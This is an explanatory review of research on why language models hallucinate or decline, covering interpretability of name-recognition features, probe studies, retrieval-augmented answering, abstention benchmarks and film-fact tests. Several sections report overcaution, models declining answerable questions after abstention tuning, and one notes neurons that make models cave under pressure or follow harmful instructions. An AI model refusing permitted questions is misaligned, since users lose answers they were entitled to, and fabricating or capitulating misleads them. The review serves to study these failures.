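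To test whether these features affect what a chat model does, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Without any changes, the model declined some of them. Turning up the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often than it did without changes, and it made up an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-name signal, the model declined far less often.

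The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, which had only been pre-trained, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Google's developers had included examples of declining to answer in Gemma 2's tuning data. The most likely explanation is that pre-training produced the ability to recognise names and tuning then connected it to refusals. If so, tuning only has to teach a model what to do when it doesn't recognise a name, not which names it has facts about.

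Part of the mechanism is in the attention layers, where some components normally copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. These components gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and turning up the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for a known name.

The chat model's answers about its own knowledge were less reliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew a given film or song, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features changed this only slightly.

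The changes were also drastic, because the researchers added a signal about twice as large as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. More importantly, the features respond to names, and a model may have learned several facts about a film but not the one a user asks for. The researchers therefore looked for a feature that predicted errors on individual questions. The best one in an older Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text, for example on a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

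### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024 that the company has since replaced (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built an approximate copy of the model that used 30 million interpretable features in place of its neurons. They traced how these features influenced one another on single questions, then tested the result by changing features in the real model.

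Researchers tested a language model on Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. When they gave it a sentence to complete about which sport he plays, it wrote that he plays pickleball. When they asked it the same thing as a question in a chat, it replied that it could find no record of him.

According to their account, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default. A name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal so the model answers. Batkin's name doesn't activate them. When the researchers turned up the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

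This arrangement can fail when the name is familiar but the detail is not. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers' explanation has three steps:

1. Karpathy's name activates some of the "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's does.
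2. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model hasn't retrieved a paper of his.
3. With the refusal out of the way, the model produces a likely title, and its information that Karpathy works on deep learning makes a famous paper on that subject likely.

When the researchers suppressed the "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors.

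The same could happen with films. If a user asked who wrote the music for one of Steven Spielberg's student films, Spielberg's name might suppress the model's refusal, and the most likely wrong answer would be John Williams.

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, and their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features much more than the model ever did. In one test, turning up the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, which counts against their account. The study is good evidence that this mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how many false answers the mechanism causes.

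### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tried to predict errors directly. They asked six open models general trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, and trained a probe on how much each neuron contributed to the words of the answer. With a penalty on its weights to limit how many neurons it relied on, the probe used fewer than one in a thousand.

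They then tested the probes on new questions, including biomedical ones and questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the share of answers the probes classified correctly. The figures in brackets are for probes that use the same number of neurons picked at random.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
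| Mistral Small 24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The probes did better than chance on biomedical questions without any biomedical training, but at 75% accuracy, most of the answers a probe flags as false can still be true if the model rarely gives false answers. If a model gives 1,000 medical answers, 100 of them false, and a probe correctly classifies 75% of the false answers and 75% of the true ones, it flags 75 false answers and 225 true ones, so three-quarters of the flagged answers are true.

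Gao and colleagues also found that the same neurons predicted errors in the base models, and that in most of the models tuning had changed these neurons less than the average neuron. This agrees with the finding that chat models inherit their recognition of names from pre-training. Increasing the neurons' activity generally made the chat models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, including giving false answers.

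Two later studies differ on how well such probes work in new fields. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. On Gemma, a probe trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.97 on other biomedical questions but only 0.63 on trivia. A probe trained on trivia transferred much better, with an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions. These scores would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers left out every question that the model got right only some of the time.

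Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes on six kinds of task in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.78 in the field a probe was trained on and 0.56 in a new one. One probe trained to predict errors about flaws in computer code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, so it was usually wrong there. But tasks such as judging morals or the tone of financial news hardly test factual recall, so a probe for missing facts would have little to detect. The low average doesn't rule out better transfer between, say, films and medicine.

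*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors performed close to chance outside their training data, even on question-answering tasks structured like the ones they were trained on. A hospital would therefore need to test a probe on its own kind of question before relying on it.

The evidence that these neurons cause false answers is also weak. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the neurons they had selected in Gemma, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They present this as a small causal effect, but if the neurons produced false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop didn't depend on which neurons they chose. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off selected neurons in three models,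 error rates didn't change significantly.

In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues' probes selected were closely correlated with neurons the probes did not select. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, and a probe limited to a few of them picks a somewhat arbitrary sample.

### Does the model know that it is wrong?

Some probes are accurate enough to suggest that models have an internal marker for falsehood. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an AUROC of 0.952 for a simple probe on three models with about 7 billion weights. Almost all the signal lay in one direction of the hidden state, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. They limit their claims to a controlled set-up with paired examples. Even in that set-up, the direction might mark something that usually accompanies falsehood, such as an unfamiliar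 subject.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by separating two kinds of error. In the first, a model that has no facts about Brenda Johnston writes that she was born in Portland, and the answer has little to do with her name. In the second, the model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, and the answer depends on his name because training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The same association gives a correct answer when the model is asked where he studied.

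To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", and otherwise "unassociated". They then tested how well several signals could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3 8B:

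| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row is perhaps the strongest evidence that the probes do not detect falsehood. Page views contain no information about the model's internal state, yet they predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be how obscure the subject is.

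The kind of error a model is likely to make also depends on how famous the subject is. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the shares were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated errors, which probes have trouble detecting. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether the resulting answer is true.

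Their method favors this conclusion, because they defined associated errors partly by how closely the model's processing resembled its processing of correct answers. They found similar overlap in parts of the network they hadn't used to sort the errors, which partly answers this objection. A score of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors. The experiment covered only two small open models completing short factual sentences.

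An earlier experiment suggests that the information may be present in the model in another form. In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a model's representation of the main name in a question. They measured how far the noise shifted the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and has no upper limit. It averaged 0.21 for answers about fictional things, 0.92 for correct answers about real things and 1.36 for wrong answers about real things, such as one that listed toothache among the conditions treated by the cold medicine Mucinex. This agrees with the finding that wrong answers can depend on a name as much as right ones do.

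However, the noise made the words of correct answers less likely and the words of wrong answers about real things slightly more likely. The model's information about Mucinex may therefore have made the model less likely to produce the false claim. This pilot used only twelve answers of each kind. When the change in likelihood was close to zero, the detection method relied instead on comparing several sampled answers.

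*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect hallucinations without access to the model that wrote the answer, using the hidden states of a second model that only reads the text. Their success isn't evidence of what the first model knows about itself. The results rest largely on one benchmark, and the study doesn't compare these probes with probes on the first model's hidden states, which might contain additional information.

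Developers can try to train a model to decline to answer when these signals are present. Cheang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and included 1,000 of its correct answers in the training data. On new questions, the tuned model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the 28% only to 33%.

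## What happens when the supplied text does not contain the answer

Developers often give a chat model documents to answer from, so that it doesn't have to rely on stored knowledge. A pharmacy might supply its drug leaflets, and a cinema its programme notes. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetches passages that seem relevant to the user's question and the software gives both to the model. The model then has to determine whether the passages contain the answer, and either give it or decline. If the user pastes in a leaflet, there is no search, but the model still has to determine whether the leaflet contains the answer.

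### Errors at each step

In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh divided a booking assistant's work into four steps and had an older version of ChatGPT perform each one 500 times. The requests were about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions. People then marked every output that conflicted with the request or the database.

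| Step | Share of outputs in conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the subject | 6.0% | Classed a request for a taxi to a museum as a question about attractions |
| Record what the user wants | 17.0% | Entered the name of a gallery as an area of town |
| Decide what to tell the user | 28.8% | Recommended a Middle Eastern restaurant when the database had returned none |
| Write the reply | 17.6% | Claimed to have several cheap guesthouses instead of asking which area the user wanted |

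If the errors were independent, only about 46% of exchanges would get through all four steps without one. Many of these errors are misclassifications that a user would never see as false statements. The restaurant recommendation is more serious because the search had correctly found nothing and the model answered anyway.

More often, a search returns text that looks useful. Search programs rank documents by how closely they resemble the question, and a close match may not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "page not found" error its name. A passage on the usual causes of 404 errors is highly relevant but doesn't mention a laboratory.

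A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right passage. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2024), Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues had people check 1,200 answers from four now-outdated models, including GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2. The search had found the right passage for every question, but 239 of the answers (20%) were wrong.

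### Google's test for sufficient text

To separate failures of search from failures of the model, researchers have to know which passages contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, a study done largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient for a question if some answer would be plausible given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

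This definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so an assistant can apply it before replying. It also counts a text with a wrong answer as sufficient. For example, a passage that places room 404 at CERN meets the definition whether or not the story is true.

People labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched their labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched on 81%, but a live assistant can't use that method because it doesn't have the reference answer.

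Joren and colleagues then had Gemini label three larger sets of questions. In MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts, the supplied text was insufficient for 55% of the questions, although the passages come with the test. Even in FreshQA, where people had picked web pages to support each answer, the text was insufficient for 23%.

### Wrong answers from insufficient text

Among the hand-labelled pairs, the supplied text was insufficient to answer 52 questions. The table shows how five models from 2024, all since replaced, responded to these questions. The last column gives the hallucination rate, calculated from the other figures.

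| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 38% |

With so few questions, one answer changes a figure by about two percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. But every model declined at least half the questions and gave wrong answers to at least 15% of them. On the 63 questions with sufficient text, the share of wrong answers ranged from 3% for Claude to 25% for Gemma. But Claude also declined 11% of the questions it had enough text to answer.

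The models did much better on the larger sets, where GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 33% to 61% of the questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to stored knowledge, because the models could answer many of the same questions without any text. They also note that a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and that a text can supply part of an answer. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that has stored those roles can complete the answer.

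Declining to answer whenever the supplied text is insufficient would therefore remove right answers as well as wrong ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the hand-labelled questions, this would be worthwhile, because it would remove 21 wrong answers and 5 right ones. On the larger sets, it would remove right answers to between 41% and 50% of the questions with insufficient text.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and used a simple formula to decide when the model should decline to answer. For the same share of questions answered, this was usually more accurate than using confidence alone. The largest gains, a little over 10 percentage points, were for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The label made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model rarely answered correctly.

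### Why extra text can reduce refusals

Joren and colleagues report that giving models text made them decline fewer questions. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% without text to 52% with it for Claude, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, add that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text.

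The two sides of these comparisons may cover different questions. With text, Claude answered roughly 51% to 64% of each larger set correctly, so it can't also have declined 52% of any of them. The 52% probably describes only the questions with insufficient text. This problem doesn't affect Gemini's fall, because Gemini declined every question when it had no text, including those in any subset.

The effect isn't universal either. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions incorrectly without text and 44% with it, and it declined slightly more often with text. It rarely declined without text, so there were few refusals that adding text could prevent.

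Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence, but they did not test this. A plausible reason is that when a question asks for a name, each name in the supplied text, such as a passage about a film, becomes a more likely next word than it would be without the text. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) also attributes the problem to training, because most instruction data pairs a question with a definite answer and so gives a model little practice at declining. Anthropic's researchers found that familiar names suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This mechanism might also play a part, since a passage can make an unfamiliar name look familiar, but that is speculation.

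### Questions just outside the document

An unhelpful passage is easiest to spot when it is about something else entirely. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, built a harder test from 2,000 news articles published between January and September 2024. Most of the tested models had finished training before then, so they couldn't answer from memory. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the questions in five steps:

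1. It listed the main claims in an article.
2. The researchers hid a third of the claims, and the model guessed what they had been without seeing the article. They repeated this until it had replaced every claim, then went through the list again, usually for three rounds.
3. The model removed any guesses that the article supported.
4. It turned each remaining guess into a question.
5. It removed questions that the article could answer.

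The result is a question that a reader of the article might well ask. For example, one article reports that the American footballer Justin Jefferson has recovered from an injury, and the question is how his catching ability influenced his team's decision to pick him in the 2020 draft "despite his lack of speed". The article doesn't discuss the draft. Questions made this way can also assume something false, so the test partly measures how models handle false premises.

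The out-of-scope questions closely resemble their original articles, so search programs often retrieve those articles. When Peng and colleagues ran five search programs over all 2,000 articles, the programs ranked the original article first for 46% to 56% of these questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%. A working assistant would therefore often give its model an article that lacks the answer.

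Peng and colleagues then gave each model an article and a question the article didn't answer, and counted how often the model said so. The table covers about 10,000 questions. All six models are old by late-2026 standards.

| Model | Told to answer from the document | With two worked examples | Told to reason step by step and to state if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
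| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Even the best model failed on 29% of the questions when given the plainest instruction. The longer instruction reduced that to 8%. The model's failure rate on entertainment news was 9%, close to the average. Most models did best on sport and worst on science.

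Peng and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning for the improvement in the last column. But the step-by-step prompt also told the model to state explicitly when the document couldn't answer the question, which the plain prompt didn't, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The table also leaves out answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

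In a separate test, the researchers asked models directly whether a question was out of scope, and larger models answered more accurately. For three small models, they also trained a probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the article and the question. Each probe was more accurate than its model's direct answers. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B was about as accurate as the direct answers of Llama 3.1 70B, a model more than twenty times its size.

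The comparison favours the probes, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's internal activations can indicate a missing answer when its reply does not. In the direct prompt, the model was asked only whether the question mentioned people, places or other things absent from the document. A question about Jefferson's life can mention nothing new and still be unanswerable from the document, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would wrongly label it answerable. The probes were trained on labels that marked whether the question could be answered from the document. The test set also had only 216 questions, and people found that the automatic labels were wrong for about 5% of them.

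### True answers that break the rules

The instructions determine whether a model should use stored knowledge when the supplied text lacks the answer. Joren and colleagues want the model to answer correctly if the text and its stored knowledge are enough together. Li and colleagues' prompt forbids the model from using any knowledge that the text doesn't mention, so a correct answer that fills a gap from stored knowledge would count as a failure in their experiments.

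Adlakha and colleagues judge whether an answer is correct separately from whether it is faithful. An answer is correct if it gives the user the information they asked for, and faithful if the supplied text supports everything in it. Given passages about the band One Direction, GPT-3.5 replied that the group was from London, which the passages supported, and also mentioned Mullingar, a town in Ireland. Adlakha and colleagues accept the addition as true but mark it as unfaithful because the passages don't contain it.

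If a warfarin leaflet doesn't mention ibuprofen, a reply that openly adds the warning about bleeding isn't a hallucination, but it breaks an instruction to use only the leaflet. The pharmacy may have good reasons for that instruction, because its staff can check every answer against a text they have approved and change the answers by changing the text. But a patient who needs the warning is better served by a reply that includes it.

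The supplied text can also contradict what the model learned in training. If a regulator lowers a drug's maximum dose after training ends, the new leaflet is right and the model's stored knowledge is out of date. But the stored knowledge may be right if, for example, a cast list contains a misprint. Instructing the model to follow the text tells it which source to use, but doesn't establish which is correct. Scoring is also harder when the text disagrees with the reference answer. Joren and colleagues found that this disagreement explained some apparent errors on questions where the text was sufficient, so a model could be marked wrong for reading its source accurately.

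Adlakha and colleagues recommend K-Precision as an easy way to measure faithfulness. It is the share of an answer's words that also appear in the supplied text. Of the simple word-matching measures they tried, it agreed best with human judgments. But it can't detect when an answer combines the right words into a wrong claim. For example, the cast list of *Jaws* contains every name in "Robert Shaw played Hooper" but contradicts the statement.

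Models don't always obey an instruction to stay within the supplied text. Li and colleagues gave models questions with related passages that held too little information to answer them, and told the models to use only the passages and to reply "Not Provided" if these were insufficient. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Not Provided" 52% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 84%, though both models are long out of date. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports a similar result for small models.

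Many companies set a different limit by telling an assistant, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), to discuss only one subject. None of these experiments tests such a limit directly. The closest is the first step in the booking study, where ChatGPT put 6% of requests under the wrong subject. An assistant that made similar mistakes would refuse some on-topic questions and accept some off-topic ones.

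Even a perfect subject limit would do little to prevent false answers within the subject. An assistant restricted to films would decline a question about tax, but it would have no reason to decline one about the composer of an obscure student film. The pharmacy's assistant would treat the ibuprofen question as part of its subject, although the leaflet doesn't cover it. Developers therefore need a separate instruction for questions that are on the subject but that the text doesn't answer.

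### Training a model to stay with its text

BeInfo, a method from the London company PolyAI, trains models on conversations in which some of the supplied text is irrelevant. In *Dial BEINFO for Faithfulness* (2023), Razumovskaia, Vulić and colleagues took two public collections of conversations based on Wikipedia and added four random passages to the correct one for each reply. They also added conversations, equal to 10% of the original data, in which all five passages were irrelevant and the model had to learn a fixed reply, "Could you please clarify or rephrase the query?"

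Three sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, were tested on questions about cooking, travel and films that were not in the training data. A score for how closely the replies matched the supplied text in meaning rose from 68 to 78 for the smallest model, from 71 to 76 for the middle one and from 67 to 80 for the largest. K-Precision started between 90% and 94% and rose to 100% for all three. Similarity to the reference answers changed little, though it fell slightly for the largest model.

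Razumovskaia and colleagues also tested the largest version on 200 real conversations with hotel guests. GPT-4 rated each reply on a scale from 0 (wrong information) to 6 (a perfect answer).

| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion weights, without BeInfo | 3.55 |
| With BeInfo on the public conversations | 3.98 |
| With BeInfo on 2,000 hotel examples | 4.46 |
| With both | 4.81 |
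| GPT-4 | 4.63 |

A reply that the information was not available, or a general request to rephrase, usually scored 4. An assistant that gave only such replies would have averaged about 4, slightly above the version trained on the public conversations alone. The version trained only on hotel examples rarely gave misleading replies, but most of its replies were these safe, possibly unhelpful ones. The version trained on both kinds of data gave the fewest false replies and still gave many perfect ones.

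GPT-4 had also written the answers in the hotel examples, which may have raised its ratings of models trained on them. Two human judges ranked the three BeInfo versions in the same order, with average scores of 3.64, 4.62 and 4.95. A bigger limitation is that the irrelevant passages were random. Recognising that a passage is about another subject is much easier than noticing that the right article lacks the answer, which is what ELOQ requires.

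Li and colleagues' method, uncertainty-sensitive tuning, uses harder examples. They took ambiguous questions that have several related passages and swapped the passages, so a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage on the theory that explained it in 1905. In the first stage, a small Llama 2 chat model learned to label 646 examples as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient".

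The second stage was meant to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. The model trained on 300 ordinary questions, each with an added requirement such as a word limit, and on answers that GPT-4 had written and then revised until they met every requirement.

| Model | Right when the text had the answer | Declined when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, before tuning | 79.3% | 58.3% |
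| After stage 1 | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| After stage 1 and 300 ordinary questions without added demands | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| After both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.6% | 83.6% |

The results of Stage 1 alone show that needless refusals can do a lot of harm. The share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose by 26 percentage points, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell by 27 points. If one question in ten were unanswerable, the model would handle about 56% of questions properly, down from 77% before tuning.

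Using both stages together removed this drawback. The fully tuned model led GPT-4 Turbo by 4.2 points on a score that combines both columns. The 9.4-point lead that the paper's summary gives for overall performance applies only to unanswerable questions. In another test, where models had to answer before labelling the text, the fully tuned model recognised only 66% of the insufficient texts, compared with 84% after stage 1 alone and 78% for GPT-4 Turbo. The test questions came from the same collection as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the method works on a company's own documents.

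A failed experiment by Joren and colleagues agrees with the third row of the table. They tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions with supplied text, and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know". Before tuning, the model declined 11.8% of the test questions and got 59% wrong. Afterwards it declined only about 2% and got 75% wrong, even when all 400 replacements were on questions with insufficient text. When none of the training answers was "I don't know", it stopped declining altogether. In both studies, training on a small number of ordinary questions and answers removed most of a model's refusals, and adding some examples of declining didn't reliably restore them.

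### Needless refusals in newer tests

Later tests measure both kinds of error. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures how often models decline when they should and how often they attempt an answer at all. Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion weights that its developers trained to decline, had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted 73.1% of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, matched that abstention rate and attempted 78.7%. Two versions of Trust-Align, which learned to answer only from supplied documents, had slightly higher abstention rates, but the difference was within the margin of error, and they attempted fewer questions than any other model.

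*DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and declining without improving the trade-off. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the trained models, because the test accepts correct answers from stored knowledge. Trust-Align's training discouraged such answers, and Abstain-R1's training never included supplied text.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese and English, also found both problems. When the evidence was insufficient, many models gave plausible answers that the text didn't support. When it was sufficient, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, still declined 12% of the time, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to decline more often. The models likely declined because they couldn't work out the answer from the text.

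Larger models and further training don't reliably stop models from answering when the supplied text lacks the answer. In *AbstentionBench*, larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Training after pre-training improved abstention overall, but not on questions with missing context. Recall, the proportion of questions a model declines out of those it should decline, fell close to zero on MediQ, a set of clinical questions that leave out information about the patient.

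Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because their questions can end up in training data. *RefusalBench* (2025) therefore generates new cases with deliberate defects in the supplied text. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, counts a refusal as fully correct only if the model identifies what makes the question unanswerable. It also separates vague refusals from those that give a wrong reason. A user can look for a missing leaflet if the assistant names it, but can do little with "I can't answer that".

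Newer assistants often search several times before they reply. *MuninAI* (2026) describes one such research assistant and notes that it is no longer obvious where to put a sufficiency check, because the assistant may begin to answer, find a gap and search again. Instead, the part of the system that reads documents must quote a supporting sentence before it answers, or else decline. This makes an invented source easy to catch, but a genuine quotation can still fail to answer the question.

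## Evidence from films

Film facts are easy to check, and researchers can use a film's number of votes on IMDb, an online film database, as a rough measure of its fame. Since every film has a fixed plot, they can also test whether a model corrects a user who describes a scene that isn't in the film.

### Famous and obscure titles

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, sorted IMDb's titles by number of votes and split them into three groups, each with a third of the votes. The top group had 767 titles and the middle group 4,113. The bottom group had more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the total, including television series and short films. They sorted people the same way, by votes for the titles they were known for. They left out anything newer than 2020 so that no model could fail because a film came out after its training.

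The researchers then drew names at random from each group and put them into 13 question templates, which gave about 1,000 closed-book questions per group. They told the models to answer in as few words as possible and to reply "unsure" if they didn't know. Sun and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, so the last two columns here are recalculated from their figures.

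| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, top | 59.3% | 14.8% | 25.9% | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-4, middle | 55.0% | 16.9% | 28.1% | 38% | 24% |
| GPT-4, bottom | 10.9% | 14.7% | 74.4% | 16% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B, top | 39.2% | 28.2% | 32.6% | 46% | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B, middle | 33.9% | 29.8% | 36.3% | 45% | 47% |
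| Llama 2 70B, bottom | 10.7% | 44.9% | 44.4% | 50% | 81% |

Accuracy hardly fell between the top and middle groups, then dropped sharply. Most titles in a random draw from seven million are little known, so the bottom rows cover student films and forgotten television episodes rather than moderately successful features. The sharp drop fits the statistical argument about rare facts, though votes don't directly measure how often training text mentions a film.

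GPT-4's hallucination rate more than halved on the obscure titles because it declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. But 57% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the famous titles. Llama 2 declined less often and gave wrong answers to nearly half of all questions about obscure titles.

An accuracy of 59% on the most popular titles and people seems low, partly because of the question templates. For example, when asked for the profession of T. J. Singh, known for *John Carter*, GPT-4 answered "actor", but he worked on visual effects. Yet when Sun and colleagues kept only the kinds of question that users are more likely to ask, GPT-4's accuracy on films as a whole rose only from 41.7% to 43.8%.

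GPT-4 could correctly answer some of the questions it had declined. On roughly 100 questions about the most popular tenth of the top group, it got 63.5% right and 13.5% wrong. When told to give its best guess instead of replying "unsure", it got 68.8% right and 16.7% wrong. That is about five more right answers and three more wrong ones, so guessing slightly raised the score if each error cancels one right answer, but the sample is too small to establish much.

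The study also compared LLaMA 13B, which was only pre-trained, with Vicuna 13B, an instruction-tuned version. On obscure titles, tuning cut wrong answers from 92% to 73% and left right answers at around 5%. On the most popular titles, it cut wrong answers from 63% to 52%, but right answers also fell, from 37% to 30%. In this pair, tuning mostly made the model answer less often.

All these models are long out of date. Newer ones do much better on short factual questions such as those in SimpleQA, so they are very likely more accurate about famous films too. The AA-Omniscience standings don't test this, because film isn't one of the test's six fields.

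### When the model can search

Searching should help a model most where its stored knowledge is limited. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CRAG* with 4,409 questions about films, music, sport, finance and general subjects. Of these, 1,125 are about films. About three-quarters of the film questions have answers that never change, compared with a fifth of the finance questions.

The researchers gave each model either up to five web pages per question or up to 50 pages plus results from a database of facts. The model read only as much of this material as fit within a fixed length limit. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, across all five subjects. The last column is calculated from the others.

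| Supplied text | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 20.0 | 20% |
| Five web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 7.7 | 44% |
| 50 web pages and the database | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 13.4 | 53% |

With the most text, GPT-4 Turbo's right answers rose by 10 points and its wrong answers by 17. Without any text, its net score was 21 for the most popular subjects, 11 for the middle group and 8 for the least popular. Retrieval raised the score by 7 points for the middle group and 6 for the least popular, but lowered it by 4 for the most popular. The model could already answer many questions about famous subjects, and irrelevant pages led it to make new errors.

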